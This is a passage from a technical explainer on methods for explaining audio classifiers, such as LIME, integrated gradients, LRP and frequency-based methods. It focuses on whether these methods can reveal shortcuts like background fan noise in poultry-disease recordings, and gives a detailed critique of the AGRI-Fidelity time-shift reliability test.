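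The pieces can also be frequency bands or sound sources. *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift* (2025) applies LIME to equal frequency bands. AudioLIME, another variant, first separates a piece of music into sources such as vocals and drums. If a program could separate the fan from the birds, the same procedure would give the fan its own score, but the developer would have to know in advance which sources to separate.

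Wullenweber, Akman and Schuller (2022), in *CoughLIME*, compared five ways of cutting up recordings for a classifier that detects COVID-19 from coughs. (Madabushi and colleagues later tried CoughLIME on poultry recordings.) One of the five cuts the recording at its quiet points, so that each piece contains a whole cough. On 218 recordings, they removed the highest-scoring pieces and counted how often the predicted class stayed the same, then repeated this with randomly chosen pieces. The gap between the two curves, as a share of the graph's area, was:

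| Way of cutting | Gap |
|---|---|
| at quiet points | 19.5% |
| by time | 13.3% |
| by frequency | 9.4% |
| by loudness and frequency | 5.7% |
| into recurring spectral patterns | 4.1% |

Cutting at quiet points did best, but each piece contains both the cough and the background noise under it, so a large gap doesn't show which of the two the classifier used.

### Coughs added to happy speech

Time segments work well when the artifact is brief. Bolaños and colleagues took recordings of acted emotional speech and added one of 40 coughs at a random point in each "happy" one. They then trained a network to recognise four emotions. Its AUC for "happy" was 0.943, compared with 0.761 for a network trained on the original recordings, so the coughs gave the network a useful cue.

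To test the explanations, they checked whether segments with a cough got higher importance than segments without one. The average AUC was 0.92. In their example clip, the cough was the most important part for the network trained with coughs, while the word "great" was the most important for the network trained on the original speech. The cough also had some importance for the second network, perhaps because its training data contained few coughs.

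This test could not score a constant hum, because the clip would have no hum-free segments for comparison.

### Scores for every cell

Gradient methods look inside the network. The gradient of the score with respect to a cell is the rate at which the score changes when the energy in that cell changes slightly. It can be close to zero for a cell that matters a great deal, if the classifier is already certain. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, usually silence, and gradually raising the whole spectrogram to its actual values. If x is the energy in a cell and the baseline is zero, then

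importance of the cell = x × (average gradient for that cell along the way)

The importance values of all cells add up to the clip's score minus the score for silence. For the barn clip, that is 4 − (−3) = 7, with 5 from the fan and 2 from the cough.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides the score among the network's units, one layer at a time. If unit i in one layer contributes z(i, j) to unit j in the next, it receives

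R(i) = sum over j of [z(i, j) / total contribution to j] × R(j)

where R is relevance, the share of the score assigned to a unit. A unit with a relevance of 4 and two inputs that contributed 3 and 1 passes relevances of 3 and 1 back to them. The total stays the same all the way to the input.

For a linear network with a zero baseline, both methods give the cell values in the first table. They keep the fan's contribution but spread it thinly over 8,000 cells. Summing each row over time makes it visible again, since each fan row totals 0.31 and each cough row 0.03. A developer has to sum the rows before discarding the low-scoring cells, or most of the fan's contribution will be lost.

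### Pink noise on spoken zeros

Some networks take the waveform itself as input, so there are no frequency rows to add up. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, solve this by placing two calculations in front of the network, one that converts the waveform to frequencies and one that converts it back. The network receives the same waveform and gives the same output, but LRP can now trace relevance back one step further, to the frequencies. If four fifths of a reading comes from a low hum and one fifth from a voice, the hum receives four fifths of that reading's relevance. Adding these shares over the whole clip gives the relevance of each frequency, while using short windows gives the relevance of each frequency over time.

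One test of the method used recordings of 60 people saying the digits zero to nine. One network learned from the original recordings, and another learned from a version with pink noise, a random noise strongest at low frequencies, added only to the spoken zeros. Both networks were about 94% accurate. The second labelled 98% of recordings with added noise as "zero", whatever digit the person said, so it clearly depended on the noise.

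The researchers then compared explanations of the two networks for the same spoken zero:

| Explanation over | Network trained on original recordings | Network trained with noisy zeros |
|---|---|---|
| time | spread fairly evenly over the digit | spread fairly evenly, including before and after the digit |
| frequency | the main pitch of the voice and its multiples | 0 to 50 hertz |
| time and frequency | the same voice frequencies, mainly near the start and end of the digit | 0 to 50 hertz |

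Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that only explanations involving frequency can reveal a shortcut based on noise. Their own time explanation is a partial exception, because it showed relevance before and after the spoken digit, which is a reason for suspicion. This clue was easier to notice with a normal network for comparison. It also requires a gap in the target sound, which a clip from a barn where birds call all the time would not have. The noise was also easy to separate by frequency, since most of the relevance was below 50 hertz and adult voices usually start at about 85 hertz.

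The constant in their other example is even simpler. It is the average level of an electrical recording of a heartbeat. In the explanations over time and over time and frequency together, a network that classified heartbeats appeared to rely on the sharp central spike of the beat, as a cardiologist might. The explanation over frequency alone assigned much of the relevance to frequency zero, which is the recording's average level. Frequency zero was the most relevant frequency in 44.3% of the test beats. Vielhaben and colleagues consider this a shortcut, but the evidence is weaker than for pink noise, because the shape of a heartbeat affects its average level and they did not change that level to see whether the label changed.

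### The choice of window length

In an explanation over time and frequency, a longer window separates closer frequencies but blurs the timing. A window of a tenth of a second can separate frequencies about 10 hertz apart, and a window of one second can separate frequencies about 1 hertz apart.

Vielhaben and colleagues measured this with artificial signals made of steady tones. A network had to detect which of four target frequencies were present, and was right at least 99.7% of the time. They scored each explanation by the share of positive relevance that fell on the target frequencies actually present:

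| Explanation | Weak added noise | Strong added noise |
|---|---|---|
| frequency, over the whole clip | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| time and frequency, window of half the clip | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| time and frequency, window of a quarter | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| time and frequency, window of a tenth | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Integrated gradients got the same scores as LRP because the network was almost linear. With the shortest window, nearly two thirds of the relevance went to the wrong frequencies, even when there was little noise. A longer window doesn't harm the explanation of a steady tone, since the tone has no timing to blur. But a 2.5-second window, half the length of a five-second clip, would be far too long for a 0.2-second cough. A developer can compute both explanations for the same prediction because the added calculations don't change the network.

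Speech changes quickly, so explanations that use short time windows can help. In one of the two speech tasks in *FreqRISE* (2024), removing the 10% of units with the highest scores lowered the probability of the correct class to 0.139 when the scores covered both time and frequency, and to 0.248 when they covered frequency alone.

Methods that all use frequency can also disagree. *FLEXtime* (2024) compared three of them on the same kind of recordings. For a network that identified the speaker's sex, all three marked a peak near 125 hertz, a typical pitch for a man's voice. For a spoken "six", only the FLEXtime method emphasised the high frequencies, which would make sense for a word that begins and ends with a hissing "s".

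### Networks that learn to explain

Other methods train a second network to produce the explanation. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, use non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a spectrogram X as a product of two tables:

X ≈ W × H

Each column of W is a spectral pattern, a distribution of energy over frequencies. The matching row of H gives that pattern's strength in each frame. A steady hum could be a single pattern with almost constant strength. When a hum and a cough overlap in a cell, the method divides the energy between their patterns, whereas a yes-or-no mask has to keep or remove the whole cell.

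The method learns 80 or 100 patterns from the training recordings. The second network then uses the classifier's internal numbers to estimate the strength of each pattern. It is trained both to reconstruct the clip from the patterns and to imitate the classifier's output. A pattern's importance is its strength multiplied by its weight in the imitation.

On a collection of everyday sounds, the imitation chose the same class as the classifier for only 65.7% of clips, so the explanations may not always describe the classifier itself. In noisy street recordings, the explanations suppressed the background well when the class was an alarm, a dog or music. For steady sounds such as engines, powered saws and machinery, their quality varied from clip to clip, which Parekh and colleagues attribute to the similarity between these sounds and the background. Fan noise in a barn could cause the same difficulty.

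The mask-drawing network of Paissan and colleagues minimises

A × (error on the marked part) − B × (error on the rest) + C × (size of the mask)

where A, B and C are positive constants and "error" means disagreement with the classifier's original decision. A full mask of the fan in the barn example covers 8,000 cells, and a mask of the cough covers 1,280, so the penalty for size is about six times as large for the fan. With a high enough penalty, the network would mark only part of the hum.

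The optional training step that pulls masks towards the original sound could make this worse. If the developers added noise to the training clips, the method uses the clean versions as targets, which would pull the masks away from the noise. Paissan and colleagues limit the risk by applying this step only to clips whose masks already resemble the target.

*LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) produces the explanation directly as a waveform, using a network designed to separate sound sources. Listeners rated its audio quality higher than the earlier method's, and its explanations were no less faithful. A waveform can in principle contain the hum without a cough at the same frequencies. But an explanation of a shortcut sometimes has to sound like noise, so high audio quality is not always a good sign.

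### The smallest set of frequencies

Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, look for the frequencies that are enough to produce a label. Their program, FreqReX, converts the whole clip to frequencies, tries the classifier on many combinations and ranks the frequencies by how much they contribute. It then adds them in that order to build three sets:

- The sufficient set produces the original label on its own.
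- The necessary set does the same, and removing it from the clip also changes the label.
- The complete set does both and matches the classifier's original confidence.

This approach favours constant tones, the opposite of what happens with time segments. Kelly and Chockler's half-minute music clips have about 240,000 frequencies, spaced a thirtieth of a hertz apart. A steady tone occupies very few of them, while a sound lasting 0.2 seconds spreads over at least 5 hertz, or about 150 frequencies. A search for a small set of frequencies would therefore tend to find a steady tone first.

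They tested five music-genre classifiers on GTZAN, the collection with the inaudible low-frequency cue, and three classifiers of emotion in singing. Depending on the genre classifier, the sufficient set contained on average 0.1% to 2.2% of the frequencies for classical music and 11% to 40% for rock. When they combined all 99 sufficient sets for classical clips into one sound, three classifiers still labelled it "classical", although it did not sound like any genre to a person.

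For hip-hop, metal and pop, the necessary sets of two classifiers included an unexpected cluster of frequencies near 8,000 hertz. Kelly and Chockler consider this range unlikely to contain musical information. Their 240,000 frequencies also end at about 8,000 hertz, so the classifiers may have been using a trace left by file processing. The sets alone cannot confirm this, because they show which frequencies are enough for a label but not why those frequencies are associated with it.

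### Removing bands to check an explanation

Buck and colleagues tested whether explanations of a machine-fault detector give the most importance to the frequency bands that matter most. They averaged each explanation over time within five bands, each 1,600 hertz wide. They then blanked one band at a time and measured how much the detector's score changed. The table gives the rank correlation between importance and change, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

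| Method | How it works | All 14 machines | Fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | blanks small patches and measures the change in the score | 0.884 | 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | weights the activity in a late layer by its effect on the score | 0.536 | 0.239 |
| Integrated gradients | averages gradients between silence and the clip | 0.530 | 0.389 |
| SmoothGrad | averages gradients over copies with added noise | 0.400 | 0.292 |

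An explanation that includes frequency can therefore still highlight the wrong frequencies. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion has an unfair advantage in this test, because both occlusion and the test blank parts of the spectrogram.

They also trained new detectors without one of the bands. Leaving out the highest band raised the AUC from 73.5% to 76.8% on one group of machines, which suggests that this band mostly contained distracting noise. But it lowered the AUC from 72% to 69% on another group, so the result does not generalise.

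Bands this wide would not work well in a barn, because the lowest one would contain all the noise of the Mississippi fans and part of the grown birds' calls.

### Artifacts that nobody expects

In the pink-noise and added-cough experiments, the researchers knew which artifact to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for. (This is a different Adebayo from the one who recorded the Nigerian chickens.) They used hand and knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, and made one of three artifacts predict a class: a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on the artifact if adding it to pictures of other classes made the network predict the artifact's class more than 85% of the time. For a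 normal network, this had to happen less than 10% of the time.

Importance maps usually marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they often marked it when the network did not. On pictures without the tag, the maps gave little sign of a problem. For blur, which affects a large area without a clear outline, they were unreliable even when the researchers knew about it.

The team then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group learned about possible artifacts beforehand and the other did not. The table gives the median ratings:

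| Explanation shown | Not told: normal network | Not told: network using artifact | Told: normal network | Told: network using artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| importance map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| none | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Importance maps lowered people's rating of the faulty network by one point, but only to the middle of the scale. People rejected the network only when they knew about possible artifacts and were shown how much named concepts mattered to it. The concept method measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as a tag, so someone has to think of the concept first.

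Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise the numerical part of this study. In their simple example, purely random maps scored between 0.965 and 0.996 on the study's three similarity measures, almost the same as ideal maps. Their proposed test trains a separate program to tell from a map whether the network it explains relies on an artifact. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, and kept 30 of each for the final test.

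One of their artifacts was random noise on every pixel, the closest equivalent in these studies to a constant hiss. The program was right for 71.7% of the maps for this noise, compared with 79.9% for a small square and 83.1% for a stripe. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The maps therefore contained information about the noise, although Cardozo and colleagues note that people often cannot see such information. A developer could not easily use the same program, because training it required 140 networks already known either to rely on the noise or not to.

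Julius Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to data such as sound. A narrow hum on a spectrogram looks like the stripes they tested, so an importance map may well mark it. A broad hiss is more like blur or noise on every pixel. The artifact is probably harder to recognise in sound, because most people can see that a hospital tag has nothing to do with bone age, but few could tell whether a stripe at 1,200 hertz is a fan or a bird.

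### Listening to a faint hum

A person who cannot read the stripe can listen to it. Playing only the marked part removes the louder sounds that normally cover the hum. The hum is still as quiet as it was in the recording, so the listener may need to turn up the volume. A hum 30 decibels quieter than the cough has pressure swings about a thirtieth as large.

This helps only if the mask separates the hum from the birds. A mask over time leaves the hum mixed with the cough, and a listener who expects a cough will probably ignore the hum.

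Some cues are inaudible at any reasonable volume. Part of the 0-to-50-hertz range that revealed the pink noise is below the limit of human hearing, and small loudspeakers reproduce little of the rest. Playing the sound ten times faster would raise 10 hertz to an audible 100 hertz, but the listener would first have to suspect a low-frequency cue. A plot with a labelled frequency axis is more useful here because it shows the importance of inaudible frequencies.

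Other changes are too small to hear. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, an emotion classifier changed its label for a song from "calm" to "sad" after a slight change in loudness and a tiny burst of noise. Saving the sound as an ordinary audio file often removes such changes, because the file format rounds the sample values.

A listener who has never been in that barn may not recognize its hum, even when it is audible. Software that describes sounds in words might help, as might playing the marked part next to a stretch of the same recording without birds. If the two sound alike, the explanation has marked the background.

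## Testing agreement between models with random time shifts

Listening to masks takes time, and the listener may not recognise the hum. A developer can instead compare the masks of several classifiers. Madabushi and colleagues do this in AGRI-Fidelity with a committee of separately trained classifiers of similar accuracy. A real sign of disease should appear in every classifier's mask, while a quirk of one network should appear only in its own. But if every classifier has learned to detect the fan, the fan will appear in every mask too. AGRI-Fidelity therefore adds a time-shift test, which is meant to separate agreement on brief events from agreement on constant sounds.

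### Classifiers that share a shortcut

Classifiers trained on the same data often learn the same easy cue, even if they are built differently. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained three kinds of network on pictures of simple shapes in which colour and several other cues all predicted the class. All three relied mainly on colour. Abu Ayoub and colleagues found a similar pattern in sound, where both of the small networks they trained on SpurAudio had picked up the background by their first layer. Classifying clips from that layer alone was already less accurate when the backgrounds changed.

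Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, measured how far classifiers of the same task rely on the same frequencies. They used FreqReX to find a small set of frequencies that was sufficient for one classifier's label, then gave only those frequencies to the other classifiers. They did the same with complete sets, which are also necessary for the label. The table gives the share of cases in which another classifier chose the same label, averaged over all pairs:

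| Task | Classifiers | Sufficient set | Complete set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in speech | 5 | 18% | 27% |
| Music genre | 5 | 26% | 42% |
| Fake speech, ASVspoof 2019 | 3 | 55% | 76% |
| Fake speech, public figures | 3 | 48% | 51% |

The results for fake speech overstate agreement because that task has only two labels, so guessing would match half the time. For music, with ten genres, 26% is well above the 10% expected from guessing, but most sufficient sets still worked for only some of the classifiers. Acceptance could also be one-sided, with one emotion classifier accepting 79% of the sets that were sufficient for another, which accepted only 2% of the first one's sets.

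The cues that the classifiers agreed on were not always good ones. All three fake-speech detectors labelled near-silence "real". They were trained on ASVspoof 2019, in which genuine recordings have much longer opening silences than fakes, so they may have learned the same shortcut. The agreement could also be a coincidence, since three detectors that labelled silence at random would all give the same answer a quarter of the time. In either case, a developer who trusted any cue the detectors agreed on would have accepted silence as evidence of genuine speech.

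### Masks that differ for no good reason

Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because explanations can differ even when models give the same answers. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained the same speech network nine times for each of three tasks, changing only the random starting point. The tasks were identifying the speaker, the speaker's gender and the meaning of a spoken command. All the networks were about 99% accurate or better and gave almost identical answers. The researchers compared the top-scoring 20% of each explanation between pairs of networks, a measure on which random scores would overlap by about 20%. Integrated gradients was the most consistent of the four methods they tried, but its overlap stayed below 50% for most tasks. The overlap for LIME was barely above the random level.

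Shen and colleagues assume that networks this similar rely on similar features, so they attribute the disagreement to the explanation methods. The networks might also have used different cues, because a voice contains many signs of who is speaking. Agreement was much higher when the researchers explained decisions about spoken commands by blanking whole words. In those commands, a few words determine the answer.

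This matters for AGRI-Fidelity because it gets its committee's masks from integrated gradients. Madabushi and colleagues argue that disagreement under this method reflects differences in what the models learned rather than noise from the explanation. The results for speech make that doubtful, at least for scores on single cells or very short stretches of sound.

Image classifiers also agree only partly. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) ranks pictures by how likely a model is to go wrong because of a shortcut. Pairs of independently trained models shared between 26% and 53% of their top-ranked fifth, compared with 20% by chance. A committee can therefore share a shortcut on some clips but not others.

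### From four masks to a reliability score

Madabushi and colleagues use four kinds of network. Two are convolutional networks, which scan the spectrogram in small patches, and one of these is a deeper design called a ResNet. An LSTM processes the frames in order, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) combines all the cells at once. For each clip, the procedure is:

1. Compute an explanation for each network and keep only the highest-scoring cells. This gives four masks of ones and zeros.
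2. For each cell, count how many of the four masks mark it.
3. For each agreement level (at least one, two, three or all four masks), count the cells that reach it.
4. Slide each mask in time by its own random amount. Whatever slides off the end of the clip returns at the beginning, which makes this a circular shift.
5. Count the cells at each level again. Repeat the shifts many times and take the average.
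6. Compute a false discovery rate for each level:

rate = (1 + average count after shifting) / (1 + count before shifting)

The reliability score is one minus this rate, with a floor of zero. The shifts are meant to destroy any alignment between the masks that came from an event in the clip. If the masks still agree after shifting, their agreement did not depend on that event. The two ones in the formula prevent division by zero.

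In the barn clip, a cough fills 20 of the 500 frames and 64 of the 128 frequency rows, or 1,280 cells. If all four masks mark exactly the cough, the count at full agreement is 1,280 before shifting. After shifting, each mask has a 4% chance of marking any given cell in those rows, so the average count is 64 × 500 × 0.04⁴, or 0.08. Adding one to each count gives a rate of 1.08/1,281, which is below 0.001, so the reliability score is above 0.999.

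Keeping the levels separate helps if one network misses the cough. If only three masks mark it and the fourth is blank, no cell reaches full agreement before or after shifting, so the rate at that level is 1/1 and the score is zero. But at the level of three masks, shifting reduces the count from 1,280 to about 2, so the rate is 0.002 and the score is again close to one.

The last step is to remove the agreed cells from the clip and measure how far each network's confidence falls. This fall is the fidelity. Madabushi and colleagues call an explanation reliable only if the false discovery rate is low and the fidelity is high. The procedure needs no retraining and little computing. With 1,000 rounds of shifts, the barn clip requires 256 million simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

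### A mask that never changes

Madabushi and colleagues prove two theorems about the false discovery rate. One covers masks that are the same in every frame. Let mask k mark row f either throughout the clip or not at all. Sliding it in time then changes nothing, so every shifted count equals the original count N:

rate = (N + 1) / (N + 1) = 1

The reliability score is therefore exactly zero, for a clip of any length and a committee of any size.

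The theorem assumes a mask that is constant over time, but a constant sound does not always produce one. The cells in the fan's band vary around their average level, and each mask keeps only the highest-scoring cells. All four networks receive the same clip, so the fan is louder in the same cells for all of them. Integrated gradients multiplies a cell's energy by its average gradient, so these louder cells tend to score higher. If all four masks marked the same scattered tenth of the fan's cells, shifting would destroy the alignment and the score would be close to one. The hum would then pass the test as a series of brief events. Masking whole rows avoids this, as does smoothing the explanations over time before discarding the weaker cells.

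A score of zero doesn't prove that the masks mark a constant sound either. If the four networks mark unrelated cells, their masks overlap about as often before shifting as after, so the rate is again close to 1. A developer can distinguish these cases by counting the cells that all four masks mark before shifting. This count is large if all four masks mark the fan and close to zero if they mark unrelated things.

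### A sound that fills part of the clip

The other theorem covers a sound that all K networks mark perfectly and that fills a fraction ρ of the clip. Consider one of its frequency rows, with T frames:

- Before shifting, all K masks mark the same ρT frames.
- After shifting, each mask has a probability ρ of marking any given frame. The shifts are independent, so the probability that all K mark it is ρ^K, and the average count is T × ρ^K.
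- Ignoring the added ones, the rate is T × ρ^K / (ρT) = ρ^(K−1).

With four networks, the rate is therefore ρ³ at full agreement. The same reasoning gives the rates at the lower levels:

| Share of the clip filled | At least 1 mask | At least 2 | At least 3 | All 4 | Reliability at full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.44 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.38 | 0.63 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
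| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0.729 | 0.271 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rates above 1 occur at the lower levels because masks that coincide cover few cells in total, while shifted masks overlap less and cover more. The "false discovery rate" is a ratio of two counts, so it can't be read as the share of marked cells that are false.

The table also shows a weakness in the reliability score. A fan that runs for half the clip scores 0.875, but the same fan would score zero if it ran throughout. Any shared sound that fills less than 79% of the clip scores above 0.5. Adding more networks makes this worse, because ρ^(K−1) shrinks as K grows. With eight networks, the half-clip fan would score 0.992.

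How often this happens depends on clip length. Five-second clips rarely catch the fan switching on or off, but the recordings that Adebayo and colleagues collected last between 5 and 60 seconds. On the Tennessee timer schedule of 30 seconds on and 270 off, 30% of one-minute clips would contain some fan noise, and none could contain more than 30 seconds of it. Each clip with fan noise would therefore score at least 0.875 if the committee relied on the fan.

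### One score for the whole clip

Both theorems assume that the masks mark a single sound, but real masks may mark several, and the formula adds up cells across the whole spectrogram. If all four masks mark both the cough (1,280 cells) and a fan that fills 16 rows throughout the clip (8,000 cells), the count at full agreement is 9,280 before shifting and about 8,000 after. The rate is therefore 0.86 and the reliability score is 0.14, even though the cough alone would score above 0.999.

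If the fan's hum is narrow and fills only one row, the counts are 1,780 and 500, and the score rises to 0.72. The clip now looks fairly reliable, although the classifier may have based its prediction on the hum. A single score therefore depends on how many cells each sound occupies, which has little to do with how much the classifier relies on that sound.

Computing the rate separately for each frequency row would solve this problem when the sounds occupy different rows. The fan's rows would each have a rate of 1, and the cough's rows would have a rate of about 0.05. The added ones in the formula matter more here, because each cough row contains only 20 marked cells. Separate rates would not help in rows that contain both sounds, because a mask that marks the fan in every frame hides the cough completely.

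### When circular shifts give a valid comparison

Scientists in other fields use time shifts to test whether two series of measurements are related. Astronomers, for example, shift the data from one gravitational-wave detector relative to another's to see how often unrelated disturbances coincide by chance. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025), in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection*, prove that circular shifts keep false alarms close to the chosen rate when unrelated series meet these conditions:

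- Each series is stationary.
- Its values at distant times are nearly independent of each other.
- The measure of agreement changes little if a short stretch of either series changes.

They illustrated the problem with the share prices of two companies, taking a 100-day stretch of each from independently chosen dates so that the two series had no real connection. Because share prices drift for months at a time, the test very often found a relationship anyway. With daily percentage changes, which depend much less on earlier values, false alarms stayed near the intended rate.

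Circular shifts cause problems partly because they join the end of a series to its beginning, which can distort the series (Yuan and Shou, 2024, *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*). Joining opposite edges of a map causes the same problem, and Mrkvička and Dvořák (2019), in *Revisiting the random shift approach for testing in spatial statistics*, found that it produces too many false positives. *Robust Nonparametric Testing Approaches for Spatial Regression* (2026) describes the joins as "cracks" between places that were originally far apart.

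One solution is to avoid wrapping. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, cuts N points off each end of one series and slides the remaining piece along the other, up to N steps in either direction, which gives 2N + 1 positions including the original. Let m be the number of positions where agreement is at least as strong as in the original position. Harris proves that using m/(N + 1) as the measure of significance keeps false alarms within the intended rate if one of the series is stationary. Using m/(2N + 1) can produce twice as many false alarms as intended, because neighbouring positions give similar results. In 1,000 simulations with unrelated series and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the test gave 10 false alarms. With related series, it detected the relationship 869 times out of 1,000. Yuan and Shou independently devised an equivalent test.

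AGRI-Fidelity is less affected by the joins, because its rate uses only the average count after shifting. In a uniform circular shift, every frame of a row is equally likely to land in any position, so the average depends only on the share of the row that each mask marks. Shuffling each mask's frames at random would give the same average, which can also be calculated without shifting anything.

However, the average doesn't show how much the overlap varies by chance. Suppose that each of four masks marks one continuous half of a row, starting at an unrelated random point. The masks share 1/16 of the row on average, but in about 6% of cases they share a quarter of it or more by luck. If the original masks share a quarter of the row, the false discovery rate is at most (1/16)/(1/4) = 0.25, and the reliability score is at least 0.75. In a test based on the spread of overlaps, the same result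 would be weak evidence because luck produces it that often. A developer should therefore also count how often the shifted masks overlap as much as the original ones. The conditions above do matter for that count.

Masks can violate the stationarity condition. For example, if the networks all respond to the abrupt start of a recording, every mask will mark the first few frames. The masks will align before shifting but not afterwards, so the test will show strong agreement even though nothing happened in the barn.

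Even a valid test would show only that the masks are related in time. Related series usually have a common cause, which here is the clip. A cough, a click or a fan switching on can make four masks mark the same moment.

### Noise added to the recordings of sick birds

Madabushi and colleagues tested their method on five sets of recordings:

| Set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Poultry | recordings of the Nigerian chickens |
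| Poultry with added noise | the same, with high-frequency noise in every unhealthy recording |
| SmartEars | clips from working farms |
| SmartEars, denoised | the same source, after noise-removal software |
| SwineCough | clean recordings of two kinds of pig cough |

The pig recordings are the easiest case, because they contain isolated coughs and very little background. Reliability scores were between 0.9 and 1.0, as the theorem about brief sounds predicts.

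The main experiment used the added noise. The researchers flagged a clip if its false discovery rate stayed near 1 at all levels of agreement, and left it unflagged if the rate fell quickly as the level rose. The results were:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 121 unhealthy clips, with added noise | 81 | 40 |
| 139 healthy clips, without it | 19 | 120 |

The test flagged 67% of the noisy clips and 14% of the others. Of the 100 flagged clips, 81 contained the noise, so its precision was 81.0%. It classified 201 of the 260 clips correctly, for an accuracy of 77.3%. The paper reports a precision of 80.6% and an accuracy of 76.5%, which don't quite match its own counts. A test that never flagged a clip would have an accuracy of 53.5%.

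These counts cover every healthy and unhealthy recording in the collection that Adebayo and colleagues published, so they probably include recordings that the committee trained on. They also measure whether the test detects the presence of noise, not whether it detects that the networks rely on it. Some of the 40 unflagged clips may contain an obvious cough that the networks used instead of the noise, in which case leaving them unflagged would be correct. Some of the 19 flagged healthy clips may also contain real background noise that the networks did use.

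Fidelity helps to answer the question of reliance. The table gives the average fall in confidence when the researchers removed the agreed cells:

| Clips | Convolutional | LSTM | MLP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy, flagged | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Unhealthy, not flagged | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Healthy, flagged | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

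The four networks' confidence fell by an average of 0.70 on the flagged unhealthy clips, about twice as much as on the unflagged ones. This is what one would expect if the networks relied on the added noise. Part of the difference could come from the shape of the masks, since removing solid stripes tends to raise fidelity whatever they contain.

The explanations of healthy clips may be correct despite their low fidelity. If a network outputs "healthy" whenever it finds no sign of disease, removing part of a healthy clip leaves the output unchanged. High fidelity is then almost impossible for that class, and requiring it would mean judging every explanation of a healthy clip unreliable.

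### The claim about working farms

On the SmartEars recordings, explanations of the original clips mostly had low reliability and moderate to high fidelity. After denoising, reliability varied more. Madabushi and colleagues conclude that networks trained on the noisy clips had learned to rely on background noise. They also think the noise biased the networks toward classifying too many of these clips as positive, which presumably means unhealthy.

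The two sets seem to differ in more than noise, however. From the published precision P, recall R (the share of positives detected) and false positive rate F (the share of negatives wrongly labelled positive), one can work out the share of positive clips in the test set:

share of positives = P × F / (P × F + R × (1 − P))

For the ResNet on the noisy clips, P is 0.907, R is 0.946 and F is 0.347, so the share is 0.315/(0.315 + 0.088), or 78%. The next table gives this share for all four networks, along with their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and negative clips so that the mix of classes doesn't affect it:

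| Network | Positives, denoised | Positives, noisy | Balanced accuracy, denoised | Balanced accuracy, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 50% | 71% | 74% | 77% |
| MLP | 50% | 78% | 67% | 80% |
| LSTM | 46% | 78% | 83% | 61% |
| ResNet | 50% | 78% | 81% | 80% |

Removing noise cannot change how many clips are unhealthy, so the noisy and denoised versions must contain different selections of clips. Huang released equal numbers of healthy and unhealthy clips, which fits the denoised figures but not the noisy ones.

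When most of the training clips are positive, a network can reduce its errors by predicting that label more often, even without noise, so the imbalance may explain part of the bias. Only the LSTM had a clearly lower balanced accuracy on the noisy clips, where it detected 98% of the positives but misclassified 76% of the negatives. The MLP did much better on the noisy clips than on the denoised ones.

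The imbalance doesn't directly explain the low reliability scores. Denoising might affect the scores directly, because it removes steady sound from the clips and leaves less of it for any mask to mark. Scores would then rise even if the networks trained on the original clips had used the fan only as a noise reference. To settle whether networks use the fan as a shortcut, a developer could train them on an equal number of noisy clips from each class, then test them on the same clips with the background swapped.

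The four networks in the committee may also not have been accurate enough on this data for the method, which assumes accuracy close to the best achievable. They correctly classified 67% to 84% of the denoised clips and 82% to 90% of the noisy ones, while Huang reports 96% for a classifier trained on a larger collection from the same project.

### An explanation method that missed the noise

Madabushi and colleagues also used the poultry recordings with added noise to compare four methods of explanation:

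| Method | Fidelity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| AudioLIME | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| LMAC-TD | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Listen to Interpret | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| CoughLIME | 0.15 | 0.67 |

CoughLIME had the highest reliability and by far the lowest fidelity. The researchers attribute this to CoughLIME examining limited stretches of the clip, which led it to mark brief events instead of the constant noise in several unhealthy recordings. Those events no longer line up when shifted, so the reliability score is high. But removing them hardly changes the prediction, because the noise is still there. When the researchers used only the committee's own explanations, most of the unhealthy clips had low reliability and higher fidelity.

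A high reliability score may therefore mean that the explanation missed the shortcut, so it doesn't show that the classifier avoids it. A developer who chose the method with the best score would choose the one least able to reveal the noise. The scores also varied from clip to clip, with standard deviations between 0.33 and 0.40, so a method's average is a poor guide to its reliability on any particular clip.

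Reliability and fidelity are more useful together:

| | High fidelity | Low fidelity |
|---|---|---|
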